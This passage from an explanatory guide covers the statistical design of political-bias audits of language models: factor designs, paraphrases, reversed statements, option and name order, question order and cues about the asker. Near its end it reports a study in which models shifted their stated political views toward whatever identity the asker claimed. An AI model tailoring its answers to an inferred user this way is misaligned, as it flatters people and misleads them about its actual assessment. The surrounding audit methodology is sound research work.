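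Detecting a 10-point effect on one particular question takes 390 answers per form, but an audit that averages over many questions needs far fewer answers to each. With a fixed list of 60 questions, seven answers per form to each question are enough to detect an average effect of 10 points, because they total 420 per form. If the questions are a sample from a larger population, and the effect of the form varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, each question needs eight answers per form.

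### When there are too many combinations

Every additional factor multiplies the number of forms, and ten factors with two versions each already make 1,024. A *fractional design* uses a carefully chosen part of them. For the minimum wage question, an auditor could keep only these four forms:

| Wording | Statement | First option | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise" | Supports the increase | Agree | 72% |
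| "Raise" | Opposes the increase | Disagree | 60% |
| "Make employers pay" | Supports the increase | Disagree | 60% |
| "Make employers pay" | Opposes the increase | Agree | 48% |

Each version of each factor appears twice, and the main effect of direction is still 12 points. But the apparent effect of wording is now also 12 points (66 − 54), three times its true size. Both forms with "raise" have the option order that increases support for the minimum wage, and both forms with the other wording have the order that reduces it. With these four forms, an auditor can't separate the effect of wording from the interaction between direction and option order.

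Fractions of larger designs can avoid this problem. With five factors of two versions each, a well-chosen 16 of the 32 forms is enough to separate all the main effects and two-way interactions from one another. These effects are confounded only with interactions among three or more factors, which are often small.

If the factors have many versions, it's simpler to pick a version of each at random for every request, but the counts come out uneven. With 14 languages and 300 random draws, each language appears about 21 times on average, though one might appear 13 times and another 30.

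*Latin hypercube sampling* sets in advance how often each version of a factor appears. Each factor has the equivalent of a deck of 300 cards, in which every version appears equally often or as often as the auditor wants. The auditor shuffles each deck separately, then deals one card from every deck to make each of the 300 forms. Each language appears on 21 or 22 forms, and only its combination with versions of the other factors is left to chance.

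### An audit with 134,400 possible combinations

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) used this method to audit four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3. It tested them on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, and varied the introduction, the instructions, the layout, the order of the options and the symbols that label them, and the length and wording of a political role for the model to play. For a model with a role, this makes 134,400 combinations, or 8.3 million prompts across the 62 propositions.

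The team instead drew 300 configurations for each block. Each configuration was one model at one of three levels of numerical precision, with one of five political roles or none. A block took 300 × 62 = 18,600 evaluations, and each instruction appeared in about 60 configurations. They recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the four options rather than sampling answers, so they didn't need to repeat evaluations.

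When given no role, the larger models leaned left and libertarian. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −2.73 on an economic axis from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Changing the language often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, enough to change the size of that lean considerably but not to reverse it. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move scores about as much as French or German. Instructions, answer symbols and option order also had measurable effects on most models, while numerical precision had the smallest effect. Scores were more sensitive to the form of the prompt at lower temperatures, so a model that gives the same answer every time may still change its answer when the prompt is slightly reworded.

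The audit also shows why the design should account for option order. In the test's standard order, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues' counts suggest that this happens because the social propositions are unbalanced in direction, though they attribute it to the larger number of social propositions. Agreement moves the economic score left on nine propositions and right on nine, so a constant answer cancels out, but the social propositions split 31 to 12. The surplus of 19, worth about 0.23 points each, accounts for nearly all of the 4.36. The team averaged scores over four arrangements of the options and symbols, under which a model that always picked the first option would score 0 on both axes.

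This design reversed the options but not the statements, so it didn't correct for a habit of agreeing. To check for that habit, the team counted how often a model's most likely answer pointed left or libertarian, and balanced the social propositions so that a model that always agreed would score 50%. Gemma 3 27B scored 71% on economic propositions and 70% on social ones, so a habit of agreeing can't explain its lean.

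Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored 50% on both. It landed near the centre of the compass because its extreme answers cancelled out, not because its answers were moderate. Its most likely answer was one of the two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of the propositions.

With 300 configurations per block, the design can estimate averages and main effects but not most interactions. Each of the 70 pairings of language and instruction occurs only about four times in a block. Debevc and colleagues recommend follow-up experiments on the largest interactions.

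The audit lost most of the benefit of pairing when it compared answer formats. In an English-only extension, the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option. The configurations came from a separate Latin hypercube sample, and only 12 per model exactly matched those of the multiple-choice version. Standard chat scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian, but the intervals for both differences included zero.

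Qwen 3's two chat modes, with and without written reasoning, did share configurations, and the team could detect a smaller difference between them. Reasoning moved economic scores 0.33 points to the left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). This result is still uncertain, because the interval is based on only four sizes of Qwen and the two modes also differed in temperature and length limit. An auditor who wants to compare formats should make format a factor in a single design, run every configuration in each format, and keep the other settings the same.

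Debevc and colleagues conclude that a single pass through the questionnaire gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position. Their own averages depend on the forms they included, since they gave 14 languages equal weight and half the configurations had no introduction. An audit of what American users see would need most or all of its 300 configurations in English, with the other factors limited to forms those users might type.

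## How much do answers change with the wording?

An audit's average depends on how its questions are worded. An auditor can reword a question in three ways, and each needs different treatment. A *paraphrase* keeps the meaning, as when "raise the minimum wage" becomes "increase the minimum wage". The auditor should average over several paraphrases because they are equally reasonable ways to ask the question. A *reversal* replaces a statement with its opposite, such as "the minimum wage should not rise". The auditor should average over both directions, and comparing the two answers also shows whether the model tends to agree with any statement it is given. *Loaded wording* adds one side's vocabulary or assumptions, such as "a living wage" or "government wage controls". The auditor should report any change it causes, because that change shows how the model treats users who talk that way.

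### Paraphrases and the repeat-call baseline

Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 60% of its answers, however the auditor words it. Three answers will all match only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so an auditor who tries three paraphrases once each will usually see the answer change even though the wording has no effect. To measure the effect of wording, the auditor also has to measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

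Gan, Dong and Li (2026) made this comparison in *BiAxisBias* with 200 statements about social stereotypes. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a yes-or-no answer to each statement at temperature 0. The five wordings of the question differed very little, as in "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?"

Across the five wordings, the answer changed at least once in 274 of the 1,600 model-statement pairs (17.1%). For 320 of the pairs (40 statements for each model), the team also sent an identical prompt three times, and the answer changed in 20 of them (6.25%). Five attempts offer more chances for a change than three, so we should compare these repeats with sets of three wordings. Averaged over the ten possible sets, the answer changed in 10.5% of the 320 pairs. The wording therefore added 4.25 percentage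 points, while repeating the same prompt would have produced more than half of the 10.5%.

Whether the 4.25 points could be chance depends on how the answers are grouped. Gan and colleagues calculated the interval in four ways, each time redrawing different units from the data:

| Units redrawn | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Model-statement pairs | 0.97 to 7.47 |
| Statements, each with all eight models | 0.62 to 8.00 |
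| Models, each with all 40 statements | −0.53 to 8.97 |
| Models and statements together | −2.38 to 11.06 |

Redrawing pairs treats the 320 pairs as independent, but the models reacted very differently. In one model, the share of answers that changed was 15 points higher with rewording than with repetition, while in another it was about 8 points lower. Eight other models could easily have produced a different average.

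The interval grouped by statement lies above zero, which is enough for a conclusion about these eight models. Generalizing to other language models requires grouping the answers by model, and that interval includes both zero and an effect of 9 points. The auditor should choose the grouping that fits the claim before seeing which intervals exclude zero.

The effect can be larger when the paraphrases differ more. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) changed only the grammar of 239 policy statements, for instance by making an active sentence passive, and collected 30 answers to each version on a seven-point scale. In Gemma 3 12B, a rewrite that preserved the meaning typically moved the average answer by 0.5 to 0.9 points, while two answers to the same prompt typically differed by about 0.3. All four models were small, and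 some rewrites are doubtful paraphrases. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that organizers shouldn't be able to request something else.

### Writing and checking paraphrases

Before writing paraphrases, the auditor should note who would do what in the original question, under which conditions, and whether they must or merely may. Every version has to keep these details and the same answer options. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* suggests using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before data collection. It warns that paraphrases that alter the task exaggerate the variation, and that nearly identical ones hide it. In a political audit, the two experts should come from opposite political sides, since each is more likely to notice the other side's vocabulary.

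A single word can change the task. Gan and colleagues banned "true", "accurate" and "acceptable" from their wordings because a model might then judge the facts or morality of a statement instead of saying whether it agrees. A language model can write the first drafts of paraphrases. Ceron, Falk and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase statements from voting guides in seven European countries for *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), and native speakers then checked a sample of 60.

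Reviewers can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they may be bad at predicting which one will get more support. Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, asked 12 political scientists and polling scholars to rank 11 survey questions on three issues from most liberal to most conservative in their effect. Their average ranking had a correlation of −0.16 with the order found when 1,000 people answered the questions. The experts also disagreed with one another. This result is rough because there were so few questions, but an auditor can test wordings on a model for very little money and doesn't need to rely on predictions.

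If one paraphrase produces unusual answers in the pilot, the auditor should ask reviewers who haven't seen the results to check its meaning again. If they find nothing wrong, the auditor should keep the paraphrase, because removing it only for its answers would make the model look more consistent than it is.

Ceron and colleagues measured each model's political leaning using only the statements on which it passed every consistency test. This is a reasonable way to find firm stances, but it drops the questions on which the model's answers were inconsistent, so the result no longer describes all the questions in the target quantity. Majority voting can also hide inconsistency. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) took the most common stance across three paraphrases, and acknowledges that this can mask 2–1 splits. A model that gives left-leaning answers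 to two of three wordings of every question would score 100% left by majority vote and 67% by averaging.

### Adding wording to the error bar

The *paraphrase variance* is how far the model's true average stance on a question differs from one acceptable wording to another. If each of n questions has V paraphrases of its own, with R answers to each, then

variance of the average score = (between + paraphrase / V + within / (V × R)) / n

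This example uses the earlier variances of 0.08 between questions and 0.12 within them, and assumes a paraphrase variance of 0.02, which is a standard deviation of 14 points. The auditor can collect six answers to each of 60 questions.

| Six answers per question | Standard error, questions sampled from a wider set | Standard error, fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked six times | 0.045 | 0.026 |
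| Six wordings, asked once each | 0.042 | 0.020 |

Using six wordings requires no extra calls and helps most on a fixed list of questions, where the between-question term drops out. An auditor who used one wording on a fixed list and left out the paraphrase term would report a standard error of 0.018 instead of 0.026.

To estimate the paraphrase variance, the auditor needs a pilot with repeats, for example five wordings of each question and four answers to each wording. The auditor calculates the variance of the five wording averages for each question, then averages these variances over the questions. As in the earlier pilot, the auditor allows for chance by subtracting part of the within-question variance, here a quarter because each wording has four answers. If the average variance is 0.05 and the within-question variance is 0.12, the paraphrase variance is 0.05 − 0.12 / 4 = 0.02.

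The formula assumes that each question has its own paraphrases. A phrase that all the questions share, such as "Do you agree with this statement?", acts like the shared instructions discussed earlier. For shared wording, Messing adds a separate term equal to the variance between its versions divided by the number of versions. In his simulations, intervals that omitted such terms contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

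Another solution is to use questions that many people wrote independently. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, so no single phrasing has much influence. Quirks in each motion's wording add to the between-question variance, which the usual standard error already includes. A style shared by the motions, or instructions added to all of them, can still bias the result.

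### Reversed statements and the habit of agreeing

Survey researchers call a tendency to agree with any statement *acquiescence*. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 80% of the time and with its opposite 50% of the time. Let s be its stance, the share of answers that would favour the statement without this tendency, and let c be the pull towards agreement. Then

agreement with the statement = s + c = 0.80

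agreement with the opposite = (1 − s) + c = 0.50

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2s − 1 = 0.30, so the stance is 65%. Adding them gives 1 + 2c = 1.30, so the pull is 15 points. An auditor would have reported 80% support using only the original statement and 50% using only the opposite statement.

This calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong for both statements. If it were 20 points for the original and 10 for the opposite, the true stance would be 60%, and the formula would be off by 5 points, half the difference between the two pulls. The assumption can't hold for very firm stances. If a model's true stance is 95%, its agreement can rise by only 5 points on the original statement but could rise by 15 on the opposite. The two agreement rates would then be 100% and 20%, and the formula would give 90%. The auditor can't detect such errors from the pair alone,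 but can check for them with a question that has no "agree" option, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage or leave it unchanged.

In the voting guides that Ceron and colleagues used, left-wing and centrist parties agreed with the statements more often than right-wing parties did, so a model that tended to agree with any statement could have appeared left-wing. The team therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and the models still matched left-wing parties best.

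Reversals also test whether a model has understood the question. Ceron and colleagues measured consistency on a scale from 1, for identical stances on two versions of a statement, to −1, for opposite stances. Six students scored 0.90 on paraphrases and −0.69 on negated statements. Llama 2 70B, the most consistent model on paraphrases, scored 0.89 on those but only −0.36 on negations. These models date from 2023, but Huang and colleagues found that reversals still caused the most contradictions in newer small models.

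If a model overlooks the word "not", it gives similar answers to both statements, which can look like a habit of agreeing. The auditor can distinguish the two by calculating c for each question. A habit of agreeing makes c positive on most questions. Overlooked negations make c positive for policies the model supports and negative for policies it opposes. They also move the estimated stance towards 50%.

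The auditor has to reverse the statement itself, not just change "agree" to "disagree" in the instructions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* compared questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" with the same questions using "disagree", mostly on legal texts. When GPT-4o had to choose between two named options in English, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the first option 63% of the time. It endorsed that same option only 42% of the time when asked if it agreed, and 43% when asked if it disagreed (where answering "no" counts as endorsing the option).

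The paper concludes that models lean towards the word "no". But when its English answers are sorted by meaning, all five models endorsed the statement less often under both the "agree" and "disagree" questions than in the neutral format, where they chose between named options. Some of that drop may reflect a preference for the first option in the neutral format. But if models lean against the statement they are shown, averaging the "agree" and "disagree" results can't remove that bias, because both questions use the same statement. Reversing the statement would make the bias work in the other direction.

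### Balanced and loaded wording

Pollsters can avoid agree-or-disagree statements by asking a question that mentions both sides. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, 38.3% of Americans supported a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a fuel shortage. When the question included "or do you oppose such a law?", support fell to 29.4%.

A few words may be enough to balance a question. *Comparing the Quality of Data* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) tested this in two national telephone polls in 2002. Half of the respondents heard a short question asking whether the government "is or is not doing enough" to protect citizens' rights during the war on terrorism. The other half heard a longer version that stated both positions in full. In the first poll, 67.4% answered "enough" to the short version and 66.5% to the long one, compared with 64.2% and 63.6% in the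 second.

Even combined, the two polls don't rule out a difference of up to about 5 points, and they tested only one question. Neither included an unbalanced version, so they don't show how much balancing mattered for that question. "Should or should not" is a sensible default for an audit, and auditors can include a longer version among the paraphrases to check whether models respond as people did.

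Loaded wording can have far larger effects. Kaufman cites an experiment in which 85% of people would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, and 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

Language models also follow such cues. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers favored the side whose terms the question used, with an average difference of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. When the questions contained opposing assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy, the difference was 1.14 points. Random variation would have moved answers in both directions, so this is a systematic response to the wording.

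Models differed greatly in how much the wording changed their answers. Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Two models with the same average stance could therefore give very different answers to users who describe an issue in their own side's terms.

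Averaging answers to a left-loaded and a right-loaded version of a question may not recover the neutral stance, because the two effects don't necessarily cancel. Compared with plainly worded questions from national election surveys, wording from the broadly liberal side moved answers 0.74 points towards that side, while wording from the other side moved them only 0.23 points the opposite way. The average of the two would therefore be about 0.26 points from the survey baseline. An audit should estimate slant from plain wordings and publish the answers to each side's loaded wording separately.

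## How should the order of options, names and questions be handled?

A model's answer can depend on which option comes first in a list, which party the prompt names first, and which questions the model has already answered in the same conversation. An auditor can balance out the effects of option and name order by using both orders equally often, and can remove the effect of earlier questions by asking each question in a new conversation.

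### A position or a label

Options in a list often have labels, such as A and B. If a model picks A too often, the cause could be A's position at the top of the list or the letter. Swapping the options doesn't separate these causes if the top one is always labeled A. The auditor has to show each option in both positions with both labels, which makes four forms for two options.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, crossed position and label in this way. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third set, or farther from it. They filled the sets at random, so neither option should have won much more than half the time. When the options had letters, GPT-4 chose B over C in 74% of cases but chose the option listed first in only 54%. These figures imply that B won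 about 78% of the time when it came first and 71% when it came second, so the letter mattered much more than the position.

Replacing the letters with % and * almost removed GPT-4's preference for one label over the other, but it then chose the first option 73% of the time. Brucks and Toubia suggest that it relied more on position when the labels provided fewer cues.

The most biased prompts tested in the study asked which set was closer and labelled the first option B. With these prompts, GPT-4 chose one option 91.67% of the time. *GYROval* cites this as the rate for a single slot, but it combines a position effect and a label effect.

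The favoured letter varies between models. *GYROval* describes an experiment by Zheng and co-workers in which LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C. It also reports that *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found a preference for "A" across 43 models, even with the options in random order. Political audits can often avoid this letter bias by leaving out the letters and asking for the words of the option, such as "raise" or "leave unchanged", though the order of the options can still affect the answer.

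Telling the model that the order and labels have been randomized doesn't remove order bias. When Brucks and Toubia added a sentence saying so, GPT-4 still chose the first option 64% of the time. The same sentence made Llama 3.1 favour the second option instead.

### How large are position effects?

In telephone polls, people tend to favour the last option they hear. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 Gallup split-ballot experiments from 1995 to 2000 that each reversed the order of two options. On average, an option gained 2.19 points from coming last rather than first. The last option had a significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first in 1.8%. The effect was larger for hard-to-understand questions. It averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, compared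 with 0.6 among those with some college education.

People who hear a list of options tend to favour the later ones. One reason may be that they can't think much about the first option while the interviewer is reading out the second. That reason doesn't apply to a model, which receives the whole list as text. People who read a list tend to favour the first option, but models don't reliably do so.

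Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a large preference for later options in Phi-3-mini, a small model. They gave it 193 questions from the World Values Survey, told it to answer as a member of various groups, and reversed the answer scale for half the samples. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders. For example, the German persona's average was 0.48 in the original order and 0.27 in reverse.

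In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) found a much smaller effect of option order. They gave 17 models questionnaires that measure authoritarian attitudes. Reversing the options raised the average rate of authoritarian answers by 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.13) when the models chose from a list, and lowered it by 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.06) when they answered in free text. Einwiller and colleagues concluded that option order did not significantly affect these results.

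But a small change in that average doesn't rule out large position effects. Opposite shifts can cancel out across models, and also within a model, because the questionnaires include statements worded in both directions. If half the statements are authoritarian and half are anti-authoritarian, a model that always picks the last option scores 50% in either order, even though reversing the scale changes all its answers.

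The figures of 0.20 and 0.03 could therefore both be right. Williams and colleagues measured a shift in the answers of one small model, and suggest that the model's size may explain the strong effect. Einwiller and colleagues measured the net change in a score built from balanced statements, which partly protect it from such shifts. How strongly a model favours one option probably matters too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites research that attributes position effects to a model's uncertainty between its top choices. Brucks and Toubia filled their sets at random, so GPT-4 had little reason to prefer either option. Reordering the options should have less effect on a political question where the model strongly favours one answer.

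Even very small order effects can be detected in large samples. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose among five responses to scenarios about military escalation, with the order shuffled each time. If order had no effect, each position would get about 20% of the answers. Over 29,580 answers, the first position got 22.1% and the second 18.8%. This difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it would change the conclusions of few audits.

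Small average effects can hide changes in individual answers. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of statements in both orders. It favoured the second statement slightly in one study (by 0.036 on a probability scale) and hardly at all in another (0.003). Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Repeating an identical request changed it only 1.4% of the time. The Korean study found a similar pattern on a test of social bias. Using a single fixed order caused an error of only 0.21 points in the model's overall abstention rate, but 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and an abstention when the options were reordered. An auditor should therefore report how many questions change their answer when the order changes, alongside how many change when the prompt is identical.

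In that study, the model abstained in 92.6% of cases when "unknown" was listed first and in about 95% when it was listed second or third. Moving a neutral option could likewise change how neutral a model appears in a political audit.

### Correcting for position

Suppose a model must choose between raising the minimum wage and leaving it unchanged. It chooses "raise" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second. The calculation used for reversed statements also separates the stance, s, from the pull towards the first position, c:

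chosen when first = s + c = 0.70

chosen when second = s − c = 0.40

The balanced estimate, s, is 55% and the position pull, c, is 15 points. An auditor who used only one order would have reported either 70% or 40%. Measured the same way, the average pull in the Gallup experiments was about 1.1 points towards the last option, half the 2.19-point difference.

With 100 independent answers in each order, both numbers have the same standard error:

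SE = ½ × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.034

The 95% interval runs from 48% to 62% for the stance and from 8 to 22 points for the pull. This audit has shown that the model favours the first option, but not that it favours raising the minimum wage.

Balancing the order needs no extra answers. If the budget allows 20 answers to a question, the auditor can collect ten in each order. *GYROval* describes a test by Wang and colleagues that compared repeated sampling with balanced orders at equal cost. Balancing raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

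If a question has more than two options, the auditor can rotate the list so that each option appears in each position once. Five options need five versions of the question, whereas using every possible order would take 120. A scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" should stay in sequence, so the auditor should reverse it for half the answers.

*Stance Drift* (2026) offers a reason to keep the usual positive-to-negative order. Most questionnaires use it, so any position effect could count as part of how people really communicate. That argument makes sense for an audit of software that always lists its options in one order, but it doesn't justify using a single order to measure a model's stance in general.

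### When the balanced estimate contains no stance

A model that always picks the first option chooses "raise" 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. Its balanced estimate is 50%, the same as for a model that chooses each policy half the time in either order, so the position pull is needed to distinguish them.

| "Raise" chosen when first | "Raise" chosen when second | Balanced estimate | Position pull |
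|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| 100% | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

Balancing can also make a firm stance look weak. The equations above assume that position adds or subtracts the same amount in each order. But perhaps the model simply takes the first option in a share g of its answers, and otherwise chooses "raise" with probability t. Then

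chosen when first = g + (1 − g) × t

chosen when second = (1 − g) × t

so g is the difference between the two percentages, and t is the second one divided by 1 − g. For the model that chose "raise" 70% and 40% of the time, g is 30% and t is 57%, close to the balanced estimate. For the model in the last row, g is 60% and t is 100%. This model favours raising the minimum wage whenever it isn't just taking the first option, yet its balanced estimate is only 70%. For the model that always picks the first option, g is 100% and t is 0 divided by 0, so the answers contain no information about its stance.

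An auditor can't tell from the two percentages alone which description is correct. The auditor should therefore publish the balanced estimate and the position pull for each question, and should not call a model neutral based on a 50% estimate when the pull is large. Asking the question in free text, without listed options, may reveal a stance that the forced choice hid.

According to *GYROval*, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that models' answers to real surveys tended towards uniform randomness after adjustment for order and labels. Brucks and Toubia got almost perfect balance by taking the majority answer across all 32 versions of each prompt (50.01% for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1), but they note that a coin flip would also be unbiased. They therefore ran a separate experiment with single words and found that combining prompts also improved accuracy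 against a rough measure of similarity. A political audit can't check accuracy this way because contested questions have no agreed correct answers.

### Democrats or Republicans first

In August 2023, a dispute over ChatGPT showed what can happen when an audit doesn't vary the order of names. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, reported a "significant and systematic political bias" towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. They asked the model to answer the Political Compass Test as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They counted it as slanted towards the Democrats if its own answers were closer to the Democrat's. They ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the questions each time.

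The prompt reproduced in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* asked for the model's choice, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's, without shuffling the parties. Colin Fraser, a critic who tried the prompt on ChatGPT, also found more agreement with the Democrat, but only when the Democrat came first. When he swapped the parties, ChatGPT agreed more often with the Republican. It agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time, according to posts quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*.

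If ChatGPT agreed with the party named first 81% of the time in both orders, and each answer matched only one party, then it agreed with the Democrat 81% of the time when the Democrat came first and 19% when the Republican did. The average across the two orders would be 50%, and naming a party first would raise agreement with it 31 points above that average.

Fraser's test shows that the design used by Motoki and colleagues couldn't distinguish a slant towards Democrats from a tendency to agree with the first party named. Repeating the questionnaire 100 times made their estimate more precise but didn't remove this problem, because every run named the parties in the same order. The test doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, since Motoki and colleagues had used an older model, text-davinci-003, and not ChatGPT itself.

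The layout of the prompt may explain the effect, because the model wrote the first party's answer immediately after its own and may have repeated what it had just written. If so, swapping the parties would change the model's imitation of each party but not its own answer. An auditor can check this by comparing the model's own answers under the two orders. It would be safer to ask for the three answers in separate conversations, or to replace the imitated partisans with survey data from real ones.

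When prompts name two sides, including requests to compare two candidates or summarise a debate, half should name one side first and half the other. The auditor should publish the results for each order.

### The Communist reporters

Earlier questions can affect answers as much as the options do. In 1948, the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist newspaper reporters come in and report the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. Half the sample got the questions in each order. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. The table shows the share who said yes.

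| Reporters to admit | 1948, asked first | 1948, asked second | 1980, asked first | 1980, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist | 36% | 73% | 55% | 75% |
| American | 90% | 66% | 82% | 64% |

The usual explanation is a norm of fairness. People who had just supported access for American reporters found it hard to deny it to Communist ones, and people who had just refused it to Communist reporters were less willing to demand it for American ones. In a later experiment by Schuman, Kalton and Jacob Ludwig, the effect persisted even when 17 other questions separated the two questions.

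Question order also determined how much opinion seemed to have changed. Between 1948 and 1980, support for admitting Communist reporters rose by 19 points when that question came first, but by only 2 points when it came second. An auditor who compares two versions of a model should therefore keep the preceding questions the same, or remove them.

The experiment suggests that making mirror-image requests in the same conversation is risky. In 1948, support for the two groups of reporters differed by 54 points when comparing only answers to whichever question came first. Among people who were asked about American reporters first, the gap was only 17 points. Similarly, a model that has just written a joke about Democrats might match its tone when the same user asks for one about Republicans. The audit would then miss a difference that affects users who ask for only one of the jokes.

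### When to use a fresh conversation

Each question should be asked in a new conversation by default. Brookings' *The politics of AI* tested ChatGPT in April 2023, using a new chat for each assertion and another for its opposite, and found, as expected, that the order of the pair made no difference.

When an audit puts a whole questionnaire into one conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones. AI Snake Oil reports strong evidence that ChatGPT eventually began answering every question in the 2023 prompt the same way. The answers also form a cluster, so a hundred runs of a 62-question test produce 6,200 answers but only 100 independent conversations. Shuffling the questions prevents one particular order from biasing the average, but it doesn't make the answers independent.

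Some audits should study order on purpose, because users often ask several political questions in a row. To test whether a question about crime changes a model's stance on immigration, the auditor can ask the immigration question in three kinds of conversation: on its own, after the crime question, and after a nonpolitical question of similar length. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the crime question's subject from the effect of having any earlier text. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 390 answers per form, and each conversation provides only one answer to the immigration question, so the auditor needs about 390 conversations of each kind.

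The auditor must also decide whether the earlier answers in a prompt should be the model's own or written by the auditor. In one design from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, each new prompt contains all the previous questions and the model's answers to them. This resembles a real conversation, but the earlier answers vary from one run to the next. To test whether a particular stance affects the next answer, the auditor can write the earlier answer, choosing at random between a left-wing and a right-wing version.

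Results on question order may not apply to other models. In *CAPE* (2025), the personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable across question orders, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when questions about the same trait appeared together. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the influence of earlier answers can also vary with the model's release and the system prompt. Auditors who study question order should therefore repeat the test after each update, using the product's own system prompt.

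## Does the model answer differently depending on who seems to be asking?

People adjust their answers to the person asking. In a 2016 telephone survey, Black respondents who had heard of the Black Lives Matter movement were more likely to say they strongly supported it if they thought their interviewer was Black (58%) than if they thought the interviewer was white (44%), according to Pew Research Center's *Many poll respondents guess wrong on their interviewer’s race or ethnicity* (2017). Pollsters call this an *interviewer effect* and often attribute it to politeness towards a stranger. It mostly affects answers on sensitive subjects. Gallup reported in 2004 that the interviewer's perceived race made little or no difference to answers on the large majority of its questions.

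Some apparent interviewer effects come from who agrees to be interviewed rather than from people changing their answers. In polls before the 2008 US election, Black interviewers recorded more support for Barack Obama than white interviewers did. Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, traced the gap to people being more likely to agree to an interview with someone of their own race.

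A language model can pick up clues about the asker from the prompt, earlier messages or a memory feature. To measure how these clues affect its answers, an auditor keeps the question fixed and changes only the clues.

### The same questions from a Republican and a Democrat

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this on six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a survey that shows how supporters of each party answered.

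The models first answered every question with no information about the asker. They then answered, under six conditions, both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties, which brought the total to 30,990 answers. In the main conditions, the prompt opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". The table shows how often the models' answers to the 500 questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

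| Stated identity of the asker | Closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

With no identity stated, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions, as in earlier audits. The conservative cue reduced the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, the same cue moved five of the six models from the left half of the scale to the right half. The progressive cue raised the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats by only 10 to 17 points.

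### Were the models guessing what the asker wanted?

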